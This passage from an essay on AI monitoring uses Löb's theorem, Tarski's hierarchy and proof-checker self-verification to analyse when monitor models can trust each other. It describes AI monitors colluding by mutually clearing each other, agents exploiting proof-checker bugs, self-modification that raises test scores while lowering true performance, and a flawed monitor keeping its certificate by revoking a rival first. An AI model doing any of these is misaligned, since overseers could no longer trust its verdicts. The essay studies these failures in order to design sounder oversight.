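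M could have the same problem if the company wrote its rule carelessly. Suppose that, to allow any number of □ symbols compactly, the rule says an action "qualifies" if it is safe or if S proves that it qualifies. S can then prove from the rule that if S proves an action qualifies, the action qualifies. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so S proves that every action qualifies, however dangerous.

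Weaver's simpler licence avoids this by counting. The essay describes a theorem prover that displays a statement with the number of times "it is provable that" must be added to it. If one prover relies on another that displays 1,584, it must display at least 1,585. The number falls at each step back along the chain, so the chain must end with a prover that proved the statement directly. If a prover leaves out the number, M can establish only that some number exists, and the licence doesn't cover that. The essay therefore concludes that any satisfactory solution will probably include some quantity that runs out.

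### What M can still do

M can go through any proof from N line by line and check it without judging S as a whole. Once M has checked the last line, it has itself proved P. The obstacle arises only when M tries to accept a proof without seeing it.

Some recent systems for controlling AI agents work case by case in this way. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must supply a proof that its chosen action meets its obligations before the action can run. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed action against rules written in Lean and provably lets through only what the rules allow. Neither method requires the agent to prove that its own logic is sound. Weaver suggests a similar division of labour for successors, in which the second agent may prove theorems but not act. M₂ would then be an assistant, and M could handle its results under the rule that accepts □P.

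M can also prove that a proof checker works as designed, even if the checker uses M's own logic. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) points out that Gödel's theorem, which some people read as ruling this out, is irrelevant to whether a program correctly implements the rules of a logic. The theorem applies only to the further claim that the logic is consistent. To prove consistency, a system has to judge a weaker logic or assume something extra. *HOL in HOL* (2026) describes how the computer scientist John Harrison did both for the core of a proof assistant called HOL Light. He used the full system to prove that the system without one of its axioms is consistent, then added a stronger axiom to prove the full system consistent.

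In practice, errors in the checker may be a bigger worry than an inconsistent logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model helped find a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on proofs. Further AI testing found three more soundness problems, and an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two ways of proving a falsehood. Lean's developers have fixed all four. A sound logic does not protect against such flaws, and an agent that has to prove its actions safe has a reason to look for them.

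The same paper notes that many safety claims need only consistency, a weaker property than soundness. Take the claim that a program never deletes a certain file. If this is false, the program deletes the file at some step, and S can prove that by calculating everything up to that step. If S also proved the original claim, it would contradict itself. A consistent S therefore proves only true claims of this form. M still cannot use this argument within S to trust N's proofs, because it would need to prove that S is consistent.

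M's failure to certify S is not evidence against S or N. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, while an inconsistent one can, because it can prove anything. So a company that required such a proof before using a monitor would accept only inconsistent systems.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Most AI monitors read transcripts and form a judgement without proving anything. Critics have also doubted the relevance of this work since Yudkowsky announced it. One commenter on the announcement argued that so many designs for advanced AI are possible that work on any one of them will probably be irrelevant. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls logical certainty "an illusion" outside pure mathematics, because an agent in the real world must start from assumptions about which environments are likely.

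Yudkowsky accepted that the model was unrealistic and defended it by comparing it to chess. A description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program. But someone who can't give even that description is confused about chess and is unlikely to build a good program. He similarly thought that people who cannot solve the simple logical version of self-trust are not ready to build AI systems that safely modify themselves. This is a reasonable defence of studying the problem, but it gives no reason to think that a monitor built without such a theory will fail.

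A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggested giving each borrowed result a probability and asking for the full proof once the chain gets long. If every link is 99.9% reliable and errors are independent, a result is about 95% reliable after 50 links, and M can decide whether that is enough. Another commenter asked whether even a tiny chance of error would make the argument irrelevant. Someone conceded in reply that the problem might disappear for agents that reason with probabilities, but argued that an AI would probably still use ordinary logic to analyse another AI's source code.

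Defenders have a stronger argument against attempts to keep the reasoning exact. If the company adds the axiom "everything S proves is true", it gets a stronger system, S⁺, that can vouch for S. But S⁺ cannot vouch for itself, so M still can't trust a monitor that received the same upgrade. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* similarly proposed letting an agent hold its belief in a logic outside that logic. A critic replied that the logic and the belief together form a larger system, and the agent cannot trust others that share all of it. A defender of the proposal answered that the first agent only has to trust the second agent's proofs in the original logic, so the second agent doesn't need the extra belief. That works for two agents, but if N also has to trust a third monitor in the way M trusts N, N needs the extra belief too, and the problem returns.

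Limiting a prover's computing power doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for provers that can search only up to a fixed proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this version holds under a weaker assumption about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. According to Levine, how much longer the resulting proofs have to be is still an open problem.

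The bounded theorem can also be used to prove that two monitors will clear each other. Suppose M and N each clear the other if they can prove that the other will clear them. If there is a proof that both will clear each other, both will find it and do so. S can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both monitors clear each other, and neither is left waiting for the other. Levine presents the result for two programs in a game, where it allows them to cooperate, and warns that AI systems could use the same transparency to collude against people. Mutual clearance would be a bad result for monitors, because each would approve the other without examining its work.

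Developers already use automated checks to decide whether an agent may change itself, but these are mostly tests and reviews rather than proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls them gates. Dropping the demand for proof avoids Löb's theorem but leaves other limits. The paper uses a self-referential program like A4's to show that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Randomising the gate doesn't help, even if it is allowed to err a third of the time. A gate that tests a finite list of proposals for a fixed amount of time can reliably find one that improves the test score. But the paper also describes a series of changes in which every step raises the test score and lowers the agent's true performance. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about long series of modifications, although it doesn't show that such a series is likely.

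For a company that audits its fleet today, the Löbian obstacle mostly limits one plan, in which M proves once that its successors or copies are trustworthy and then accepts their decisions without reviewing them. It has little bearing on how well M reads transcripts.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues restate the problem for agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results, without having to prove anything. They credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing, in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust themselves, and Demski and colleagues try to show that they would.

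Under their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can also be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never has a reason to change them.

The agents in *Understanding Trust* follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects the results. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this proof unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never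 has to trust a later decision.

The other version chooses one response at a time, and trust can fail. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and ends up with $5. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself to coordinate its choices.

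Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems are absent. Their main theorem can be put in terms of M. Suppose M can lock in today the verdict it will give on a transcript tomorrow. The proof compares locking in with leaving the decision open:

1. Locking in a verdict is worth no more than pretending to lock it in and then giving that same verdict tomorrow.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action today and a verdict tomorrow.
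3. M expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's verdict is whichever one belongs to the best combination, even though M doesn't yet know which that is.
4. The verdict that belongs to the best combination is also the one that looks best when M considers tomorrow's decision alone.
5. M knows that it will choose tomorrow's verdict in this way, so it loses nothing by leaving the decision open.

The proof works even if M cannot predict tomorrow's verdict, as the Vingean principle requires. But it allows each self-modification to change only one later response, and its third step is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare that assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The proof also requires M to have accurate expectations about its own expectations. A method exists for reasoning consistently about such expectations, but no computer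 could run it in practice. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and the assumptions as unrealistic.

Even a complete theorem of this kind would not show the company that M's verdicts are correct. M judges its future decisions by its own beliefs and goals, so if training left it with a blind spot, it could approve of keeping that blind spot. Demski and colleagues treat the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI as a separate application, in which the human decides whether to modify the AI.

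A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 call for help with this research, asks whether one could avoid the obstacle by accepting a "fixed meta level", a part of the system that stays the same while the rest becomes more capable. The company could do something similar by preventing every agent, including M, from changing M's code or appointing its successor. M would then never have to approve its equals, and people would decide when to replace M.

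## Designs that place the monitor above what it judges

A company that never lets monitor M approve M's equals has in effect given M a rank. Logicians began ranking things this way in the early twentieth century to avoid paradoxes about sets and truth.

Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, then by definition it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Russell's remedy was type theory, in which every set has a type and can contain only things of lower types. No set can then be a member of itself, so the question of whether R contains itself cannot arise.

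Alfred Tarski ranked languages. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the lowest language, L₀, has no word for its own truth. L₁ has the word "true₁", which applies only to sentences of L₀. L₂ has "true₂", which applies to sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. No language in the series can express the liar sentence, because that would require a word for truth that covers the sentence it appears in.

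The company can copy this arrangement with a typed design. It puts A1 to A5 at level 0, M at level 1 and N at level 2, and gives each monitor a verdict form that accepts only the names of lower-level systems. M can report on A3, and N can report on M. M cannot enter "M is flawed", and it cannot enter anything about N either, so the postcard paradox disappears too.

### Why truth needs a richer language

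Tarski's undefinability theorem, published in 1933, explains why a language cannot simply contain its own word for truth. Take the language of arithmetic and give each sentence P a number, ⌜P⌝. The theorem states that no formula True(x) in this language satisfies

True(⌜P⌝) ↔ P

for every sentence P of the language. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the proof of Löb's theorem. For any candidate formula True(x), there is a sentence λ equivalent to "not True(⌜λ⌝)". If the candidate worked for every sentence, True(⌜λ⌝) would be equivalent to λ, and therefore to its own denial.

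This result does not apply to provability. Arithmetic can express "S proves P", and the sentence "S does not prove this sentence" leads to no contradiction. If S is consistent, the sentence is true and S cannot prove it.

A language that describes sets of numbers as well as numbers is rich enough to define truth for arithmetic, but it cannot define truth for itself. So if the fleet's records are in a language at least as expressive as arithmetic, M can write "I have proved this" in that language, but it needs a richer one to define "this record is true" correctly for every record.

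### A test for whether levels exist

Fixed ranks rule out a lot of harmless self-reference along with the paradoxes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most people now consider them too drastic a solution. For example, if M has a single level, the company cannot ask it to audit its own decisions from last month, even though those decisions are on file and auditing them would not create a contradiction.

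In 1937, the philosopher W. V. Quine found a lighter method for sets that doesn't assign them types. A formula may define a set if one can number its variables so that v's number is one higher than u's wherever the formula has "u is a member of v", and the two numbers match wherever it has "u = v". Russell's formula, "x is not a member of x", fails because x would need a number one higher than its own.

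In the 1980s, the computer scientists Krzysztof Apt, Howard Blair and Adrian Walker developed a similar test for logic programs, which are lists of rules such as "conclude X if Y holds and Z does not". Applied to an audit, the test has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each verdict to everything it depends on.
2. Mark the arrow if the dependence passes through a negation, as when a verdict requires that some other verdict is absent.
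3. Look for a cycle, a route along the arrows that returns to its start, that contains a marked arrow.

If there is no such cycle, levels can be assigned so that every unmarked arrow leads to the same level or a lower one, and every marked arrow leads to a lower one.

Consider part of the fleet, with an added program, F, that scans file logs for forbidden deletions:

| Verdict | Depends on | Marked? | Level |
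|---|---|---|---|
| F flags A3 | A3's file log shows a deletion | No | 0 |
| M clears A3 | A3's transcript shows the task done | No | 1 |
| | F flags A3 (must be absent) | Yes | |
| N faults M | M clears A3 | No | 1 |
| | A human reviewer finds that A3 broke a rule | No | |
| Company accepts the audit | M clears A3 | No | 2 |
| | N faults M (must be absent) | Yes | |

The logs, transcripts and human findings are at level 0. The arrows form no cycles, so this fleet passes. N's verdict on M is at the same level as M's verdict on A3 because N's verdict doesn't depend on the absence of M's, though a typed design would have put N higher.

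The test works in both directions. If levels exist, following an arrow never takes you up, and following a marked arrow takes you down. A cycle with a marked arrow would therefore return you to your starting verdict at a lower level, which is impossible. Conversely, if no cycle contains a marked arrow, each verdict's level can be set to the largest number of marked arrows on any route that starts from it. This number is finite in a finite fleet, because a route could collect marked arrows without limit only by repeating a cycle that contains one.

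The company can then settle the verdicts from the lowest level up. F finishes before the company applies any rule that depends on F not having flagged A3, so F's result cannot change afterward. If someone altered F to skip any agent that M had cleared, F and M would each depend on the other through a negation, and the rules could no longer be divided into levels.

Cycles without marked arrows pass the test. Suppose A1 and A2 use each other's work, so M clears each only if it clears the other. If M starts with nothing cleared and adds only what the rules support, it clears neither. Clearing both would also satisfy the rules, but nothing would support it. Passing the test therefore rules out contradictions in a fleet, but the verdicts may still be uninformative.

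Under the test, M can also audit its past decisions if the company treats each dated verdict as a separate item. M's July verdict then depends on its June verdicts, which don't depend on anything in July.

A missing arrow can make the result worthless. If an agent runs M and does the opposite, M's verdict depends on the agent's conduct, and the conduct depends on the negation of that verdict. A company that doesn't know the agent consults M will leave out the arrow from verdict to conduct and pass a fleet that contains a contradiction. It is therefore safer to judge only conduct that the agent can no longer change.

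An endless series of monitors can produce a paradox even without cycles, unless its levels have a bottom. Suppose each monitor reports that all later monitors are wrong. If one of them were right, all the later ones would be wrong, including the next. But the next monitor can be wrong only if some monitor after it is right, which contradicts the earlier monitor's report. So no monitor is right, but then the first monitor's report is correct. This is a version of a paradox that Stephen Yablo devised in 1985. It cannot arise in a finite fleet without cycles, because the levels there always have a bottom.

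### Proof systems ranked by strength

Ranks also give a way around the Löbian obstacle. Let S₀ be an ordinary proof system, and let each later system, S₁, S₂ and so on, add an axiom stating that the previous system is sound. Each system can then prove the soundness of those below it, though still not its own.

Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied series of this kind that continue past every finite stage. They showed that, in a technical sense, such series prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) caution in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* that this result is weaker than it may appear. They also describe a rule in the proof assistant Nuprl that lets a user infer P from a proof that P is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels.

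The drawback of this arrangement is that an auditor must always have stronger axioms than whatever it audits. The company therefore has to accept a new assumption for each level of auditor it adds, and any successor that a system approves must be weaker than its parent. If M starts with S₁₀ and each successor drops one level, the tenth handover reaches a system that uses S₀, which cannot approve another successor in this way.

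A higher level also provides no independent check on the lowest. S₁ contains all of S₀'s axioms, so if S₀ proves a falsehood, S₁ proves it too. S₁ can prove that S₀ is sound only because the company added that claim as an axiom.

### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar tried to avoid the steady loss of strength between generations. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which HOL Light also uses. Inside HOL4 they used a formal description of HOL, which they call inner HOL, and showed how to prove statements of the form "if inner HOL proves P, then P".

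Gödel's theorem means the proof needs an extra assumption, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Such a cardinal provides a universe of sets in which everything inner HOL proves is true. But inner HOL cannot use the same assumption to justify another such step. If inner HOL assumes n of these cardinals, the outer system has to assume n + 1.

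One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. A simple rule is to require a proof that each update is safe until the next replacement, and to check that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then have to establish only once that the proof checker is trustworthy. The problem becomes difficult when updates may also change the replacement mechanism.

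Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The current version, v₀, installs an update v only if it has a proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v). The argument then goes as follows:

1. If such a proof exists, then for every t, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). This step uses up one cardinal.
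2. If v₀ is safe before its first update, and every v it accepts is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.
3. Therefore, for every t, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to account for, so the two changes cancel. The conclusion about v₀ has the same form as the condition on v, and v can impose that condition on its own successor, so no generation needs a weaker rule than its parent.

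Someone has to accept C(t) for every t at the start. Fallenstein and Kumar justify this by assuming that a much larger kind of infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, exists. They note that this assumption is not uncommon in set theory, but no system in the chain can prove it.

The method is called model polymorphism because the proof uses a slightly different universe of sets for each t. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs but did not build a self-replacing system. MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein worked, reported in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that the two had met difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious, and that their next goal was to build toy models of agents.

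### Proof checkers that verify themselves

Several proof checkers have verified versions of themselves, which is useful mainly for finding programming errors. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison started from a kernel of about 400 lines of code and gave two consistency proofs, one for the logic without the axiom of infinity and one that adds a new axiom.

The first proof works because, without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite, and a single infinite set can contain them all. A model of the full logic must contain the whole numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that a large enough set exists, so Harrison adds an axiom stating that one does. He points out that standard set theory easily proves this axiom.

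The proof about the weakened logic covers most of the errors that worried Harrison. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such a bug produces a contradiction whether or not the logic includes infinity. Harrison modelled the renaming code closely and proved it correct. He left out the rules for introducing definitions and some features of the programming language, including one that he knew left the kernel's data imperfectly protected. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) later extended his work to cover definitions and gave a soundness proof and a verified implementation.

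Because of a bug, HOL Light could have accepted a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere is unlikely to show up in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to a different program, Isabelle/HOL, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. This second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on HOL Light's track record.

Jared Davis's theorem prover, Milawa, can replace its entire proof checker. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, Milawa accepts a new checker if it is given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This avoids Löb's theorem because Milawa never has to prove that the old checker is sound. The new checker may be faster, but it cannot prove anything new, so if the original is sound, its replacements are too. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove Milawa sound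 down to the machine code that runs it, so the original checker's soundness rests on a proof in another system.

In Lean4Lean, Mario Carneiro attempts something similar for Lean. The project consists of a proof checker written in Lean, a formal description of Lean's logic, and an unfinished proof that the checker follows that logic. A full proof of consistency needs strong assumptions. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) cites work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

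In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author, used AI assistance to produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in the definitions of inductive types, which are types built up from simpler pieces. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied that part from the official design, and the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura, who created Lean, thinks that trying to extend the proof to them would have exposed the bug.

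A third checker, nanoda, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the false proof, but because of a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura is more favourable, noting that fooling both programs took two separate bugs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Independent checkers make a false proof harder to pass off, but someone who can search for bugs in all of them may still succeed.

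Lean's developers responded with con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the program and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method.

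The new kernels were partly a precaution against AI systems that might exploit a bug instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical and reports not having seen any agent try such an exploit without being told to.

### A small checker and a very large proof

The kernels soon had a much harder proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean's users certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

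They applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret AI-written proofs:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
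- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported file, which contained no live code that could interfere with them.

Sutherland (2026) recorded the individual runs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof had 175,187 modules and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to judge the proof because they didn't support one type that it used. They reported this separately from a rejection, much as M can answer "undetermined".

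None of these checkers could have found the proof, but they could judge it because it spelled out every step in a form that a simple program can verify. In a ranked series of proof systems, the strength an auditor needs comes from its axioms, and even a small program can use very strong ones. The checkers didn't have to understand the proof either. Rubinstein, who ran a separate check and also found no errors, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the guide still leaves thirteen of the proof's ingredients as unproved hypotheses.

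Claude was involved on both sides of the audit. It helped find the proof, it wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks. But the result depends on a fixed calculation run by the official kernel and nanoda, which are separate programs, and anyone can download the files, repeat the checks and get the same result. If it had depended on Claude's opinion of the proof, this would have been a self-audit within one model family.

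A company cannot yet audit A3 in this way. Experts agree on a short, exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but they have no such statement for "A3 does its assigned work and stays within the rules." A3's transcript also doesn't include a proof that A3 behaved well. A narrow claim such as "this program never deletes the protected file" is much closer to what a checker can handle. M has to judge the rest of A3's conduct without a proof, and a limited monitor may miss what a more capable agent is doing.

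### Levels in an AI deployment

A company can enforce levels through access rules. It gives M the transcripts of lower-level systems, withholds M's verdicts from the agents until they have acted, and sends M's own records to a different auditor. It must then decide whether that auditor may be another instance of M, a model with different weights, or only a model from another family.

Having a different instance do the judging is often enough to prevent contradiction. If M′ judges M and M doesn't judge M′, no cycle arises, even if both run the same weights. Excluding systems that share M's weights or family from the audit gives no further protection against contradiction unless related systems use their similarity to predict a verdict and then act to make it wrong.

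Distorted judgement may require a wider exclusion. A new instance, M′, avoids errors that came from M's context, such as a misleading message M read earlier. But M′ can pick up the same error if the company gives it M's full transcript, so it is better to give M′ the original evidence without M's reasoning. A model with different weights can avoid a flaw from one training run, and a model from a different family can avoid flaws that come from a developer's shared data or design. In the Collatz case, Lean4Lean inherited the official kernel's bug along with its design, while nanoda, a less closely related checker, had a bug of its own.

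The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how often it misses the same transcripts as M, which researchers have to measure. Suppose each monitor misses 10 of every 100 sabotaged transcripts. If their errors are independent, about 1 in 100 gets past both. If the second monitor catches only 2 of the 10 that M misses, 8 in 100 get past both.

No way of excluding a monitor from the group it judges guarantees that its verdicts are evidence about that group. The company also needs outside checks, such as planted sabotage, to measure how often each monitor clears a flawed system.

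Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, makes the more sweeping argument that the function that judges an AI system must be structurally separate from the reasoning it governs. In Sawaf's view, an AI system can no more govern itself than a football team can referee its own match. Even if the system judged its own outputs flawlessly, Sawaf would not consider that enough, because nobody could verify its judgement independently. If the system drifted, its standards could drift with it.

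Sawaf allows that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, like a thermostat measuring a room, or if its failures are independent of those of the system it evaluates. According to Sawaf, an AI system that judges its own behaviour against its own principles meets neither condition.

Sawaf proposes a judgement layer between an AI system and its users, which would receive every input before the system does and every output before it takes effect. The system's operator would not build, host or maintain this layer, and outside authorities could inspect the layer's decisions. Sawaf compares it to financial auditing and drug approval, where outsiders have access to the inner workings of what they judge, but adds that an AI judge would have to work as fast as the system.

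The argument about verification is sound, and it is a version of the lack-of-evidence problem. The claim that a system's judgement and behaviour must fail together is too strong. Harrison's use of HOL Light to check itself was informative because a renaming bug was unlikely to corrupt exactly the proof that would have exposed it. A language model that judges its own transcripts has no comparable protection, but how often its errors in judgement coincide with its errors in behaviour is an empirical question.

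The separation Sawaf describes also doesn't ensure independent errors. An outside body could run the judgement layer on M's weights, and the layer would then share M's blind spots despite being legally and physically independent. A developer could also run a rival's model inside its own company, which would make the errors more independent but the authority less so. Sawaf is mainly concerned with authority, and the case for an outside monitor is strong there because a company that controls the monitor can change or ignore it. The paper doesn't test the proposed layer empirically, and it relies on people to inspect the layer even though it works at machine speed.

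## Where levels cannot be assigned or run out

Ranked designs require the company to fix each monitor's level in advance. This is sometimes impossible because the level a report needs depends on what other reports turn out to contain. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) illustrates the problem with an example about Watergate.

Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Ordinarily, one could check this by listing Nixon's assertions and counting the false ones. But suppose one of those assertions is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," the rest are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. If Jones's statement is true, then so is Nixon's assertion about him, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones's statement is false. If Jones's statement is false, then so is Nixon's assertion about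 him, so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones's statement is true.

Neither sentence is odd in itself. If one of Nixon's true assertions had been false, Jones's statement would have been true. Kripke concluded that no test of a sentence's grammar or meaning can screen out the sentences that lead to paradox, because whether they do can depend on the facts. Even experts can miss a paradox. In a story Kripke repeats, Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore replied that he didn't. Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his reply was paradoxical, not false.

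Monitors that report on each other's reports run the same risk. Suppose M and N each write a weekly summary of everything the other files that week, including the other's summary. M writes, "Most of N's reports this week are wrong." N writes, "Every report M filed this week is correct." Of N's ten other reports, five are right and five are wrong, and M's other reports are all correct. The summaries are then paradoxical in the same way as the statements by Jones and Nixon. If six of those ten reports had been wrong, most of N's eleven reports would be wrong whether or not its summary was correct, and both summaries would be correct.

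A verdict form that accepts these two summaries in a harmless week will also accept them in a paradoxical one. The test for cycles that pass through a negation would reject them in both weeks, which is safe but discards useful reports.

Fixed ranks have the same drawback. Kripke imagines that John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, declares everything Nixon says about Watergate false, while Nixon declares everything Dean says about it false. Each means to include the other's declaration. If a statement can only be about statements of lower rank, at most one of them can do so. Yet a listener can often work out who is right. If Dean has made even one true statement about Watergate besides his declaration, Nixon's declaration is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's declaration is true.

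Kripke therefore wanted each statement to "seek its own level", depending on what the other statements happen to be. The drawback is that some statements will turn out to be paradoxical, and Kripke's solution leaves those without a truth value. A company that wants to avoid this risk can limit each summary to reports already on file. N then can't review M's summary until the following week.

### Auditors that revoke each other

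Suppose that Dean and Nixon have said nothing else true about Watergate. Dean's declaration is then true exactly when Nixon's is false. One declaration can be true and the other false without contradiction, but nothing determines which one is true.

Monitors can get into this position by revoking each other's credentials. Suppose the company gives every auditor a certificate, which is valid unless an auditor with a valid certificate revokes it. The rule looks sensible because auditors can remove a flawed colleague, and revocations by auditors without valid certificates have no effect.

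Now M and N revoke each other's certificates. They can't both be valid, because M's revocation would then count against N. They can't both be invalid either, because no valid auditor would then have revoked them. So exactly one certificate is valid. Either outcome obeys the rule, so the company can't use the rule to decide which monitor to believe.

With a third monitor, K, there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose M revokes N, N revokes K and K revokes M. If M is valid, then N is invalid, which makes K valid and M invalid. If M is invalid, then N is valid, which makes K invalid and M valid.

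Each revocation gives the next auditor the opposite status to the auditor that revokes it. A ring therefore has a consistent outcome only if the number of revocations is even, because an odd number would leave the first auditor with the opposite of its starting status. A ring of four auditors, each revoking the next, has two consistent outcomes, and a ring of five has none. A single auditor that revokes itself also has none, like the liar sentence. An endorsement reverses nothing, so the postcard paradox, with one endorsement and one denial, has only one reversal and no consistent outcome.

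In practice, the result depends on how the company's software processes revocations. If it processes them in order of arrival and two monitors revoke each other, only the first revocation counts. When M's arrives first, it invalidates N, and the software ignores N's. A flawed monitor can therefore keep its certificate by revoking first. In the ring of three, M's revocation invalidates N, the software ignores N's revocation of K, and K's revocation invalidates M. But N has then lost its certificate because of an auditor that is now invalid, which breaks the rule. If the software restores N, then N's revocation of K counts, K's revocation of M lapses, and M's revocation of N counts again. The software could repeat this cycle forever.

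The company could instead let a revocation stand if the auditor's certificate was valid when it issued the revocation. As long as no two revocations arrive at once, each depends only on earlier ones, so there is always exactly one outcome. The drawback is that N stays revoked even after M loses its certificate.

It works better to have someone outside the ring decide one certificate's status. Suppose a human investigator, whose standing nobody disputes, examines M and revokes its certificate. Under the original rule, N is then valid and K is invalid, so the ring has a single outcome. Without that outside decision, the rules can also leave systems other than the auditors without a status. This happens to A3 if M's clearance of it counts only while M's certificate is valid.

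### An endless supply of levels

A company might try to avoid loops by always adding another monitor above the last one. Tarski's series of languages also continues without end, but it has a bottom level, and each language describes only those below it. In a series of monitors, each one can instead depend on the monitor above it. If M's verdict counts only when the next monitor approves it, that approval counts only when a further monitor approves it, and so on without end, the company has no verdict it can settle first.

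In a version of Yablo's paradox, every monitor in an endless series reports that all later monitors are wrong. The reports lead to a contradiction even though they form no loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo argues that the original paradox, which uses sentences instead of monitors, isn't self-referential because each sentence refers only to later ones, while Graham Priest argues that it is.

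According to the encyclopedia, the contradiction disappears in any version where each sentence refers to only finitely many later ones. For example, suppose each monitor reports that the next two are both wrong. The pattern "right, wrong, wrong", repeated forever, satisfies every report. But the reports are also satisfied if the pattern starts at its second or third place, so they don't provide enough evidence to tell whether the first monitor is right.

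Logicians do not fully know which patterns of reference can produce a paradox. According to the encyclopedia's 2024 revision, many conjecture that every such pattern contains either a loop or a structure like Yablo's. Michał Walicki had proved this for some classes of infinite patterns, but the general question was still open.

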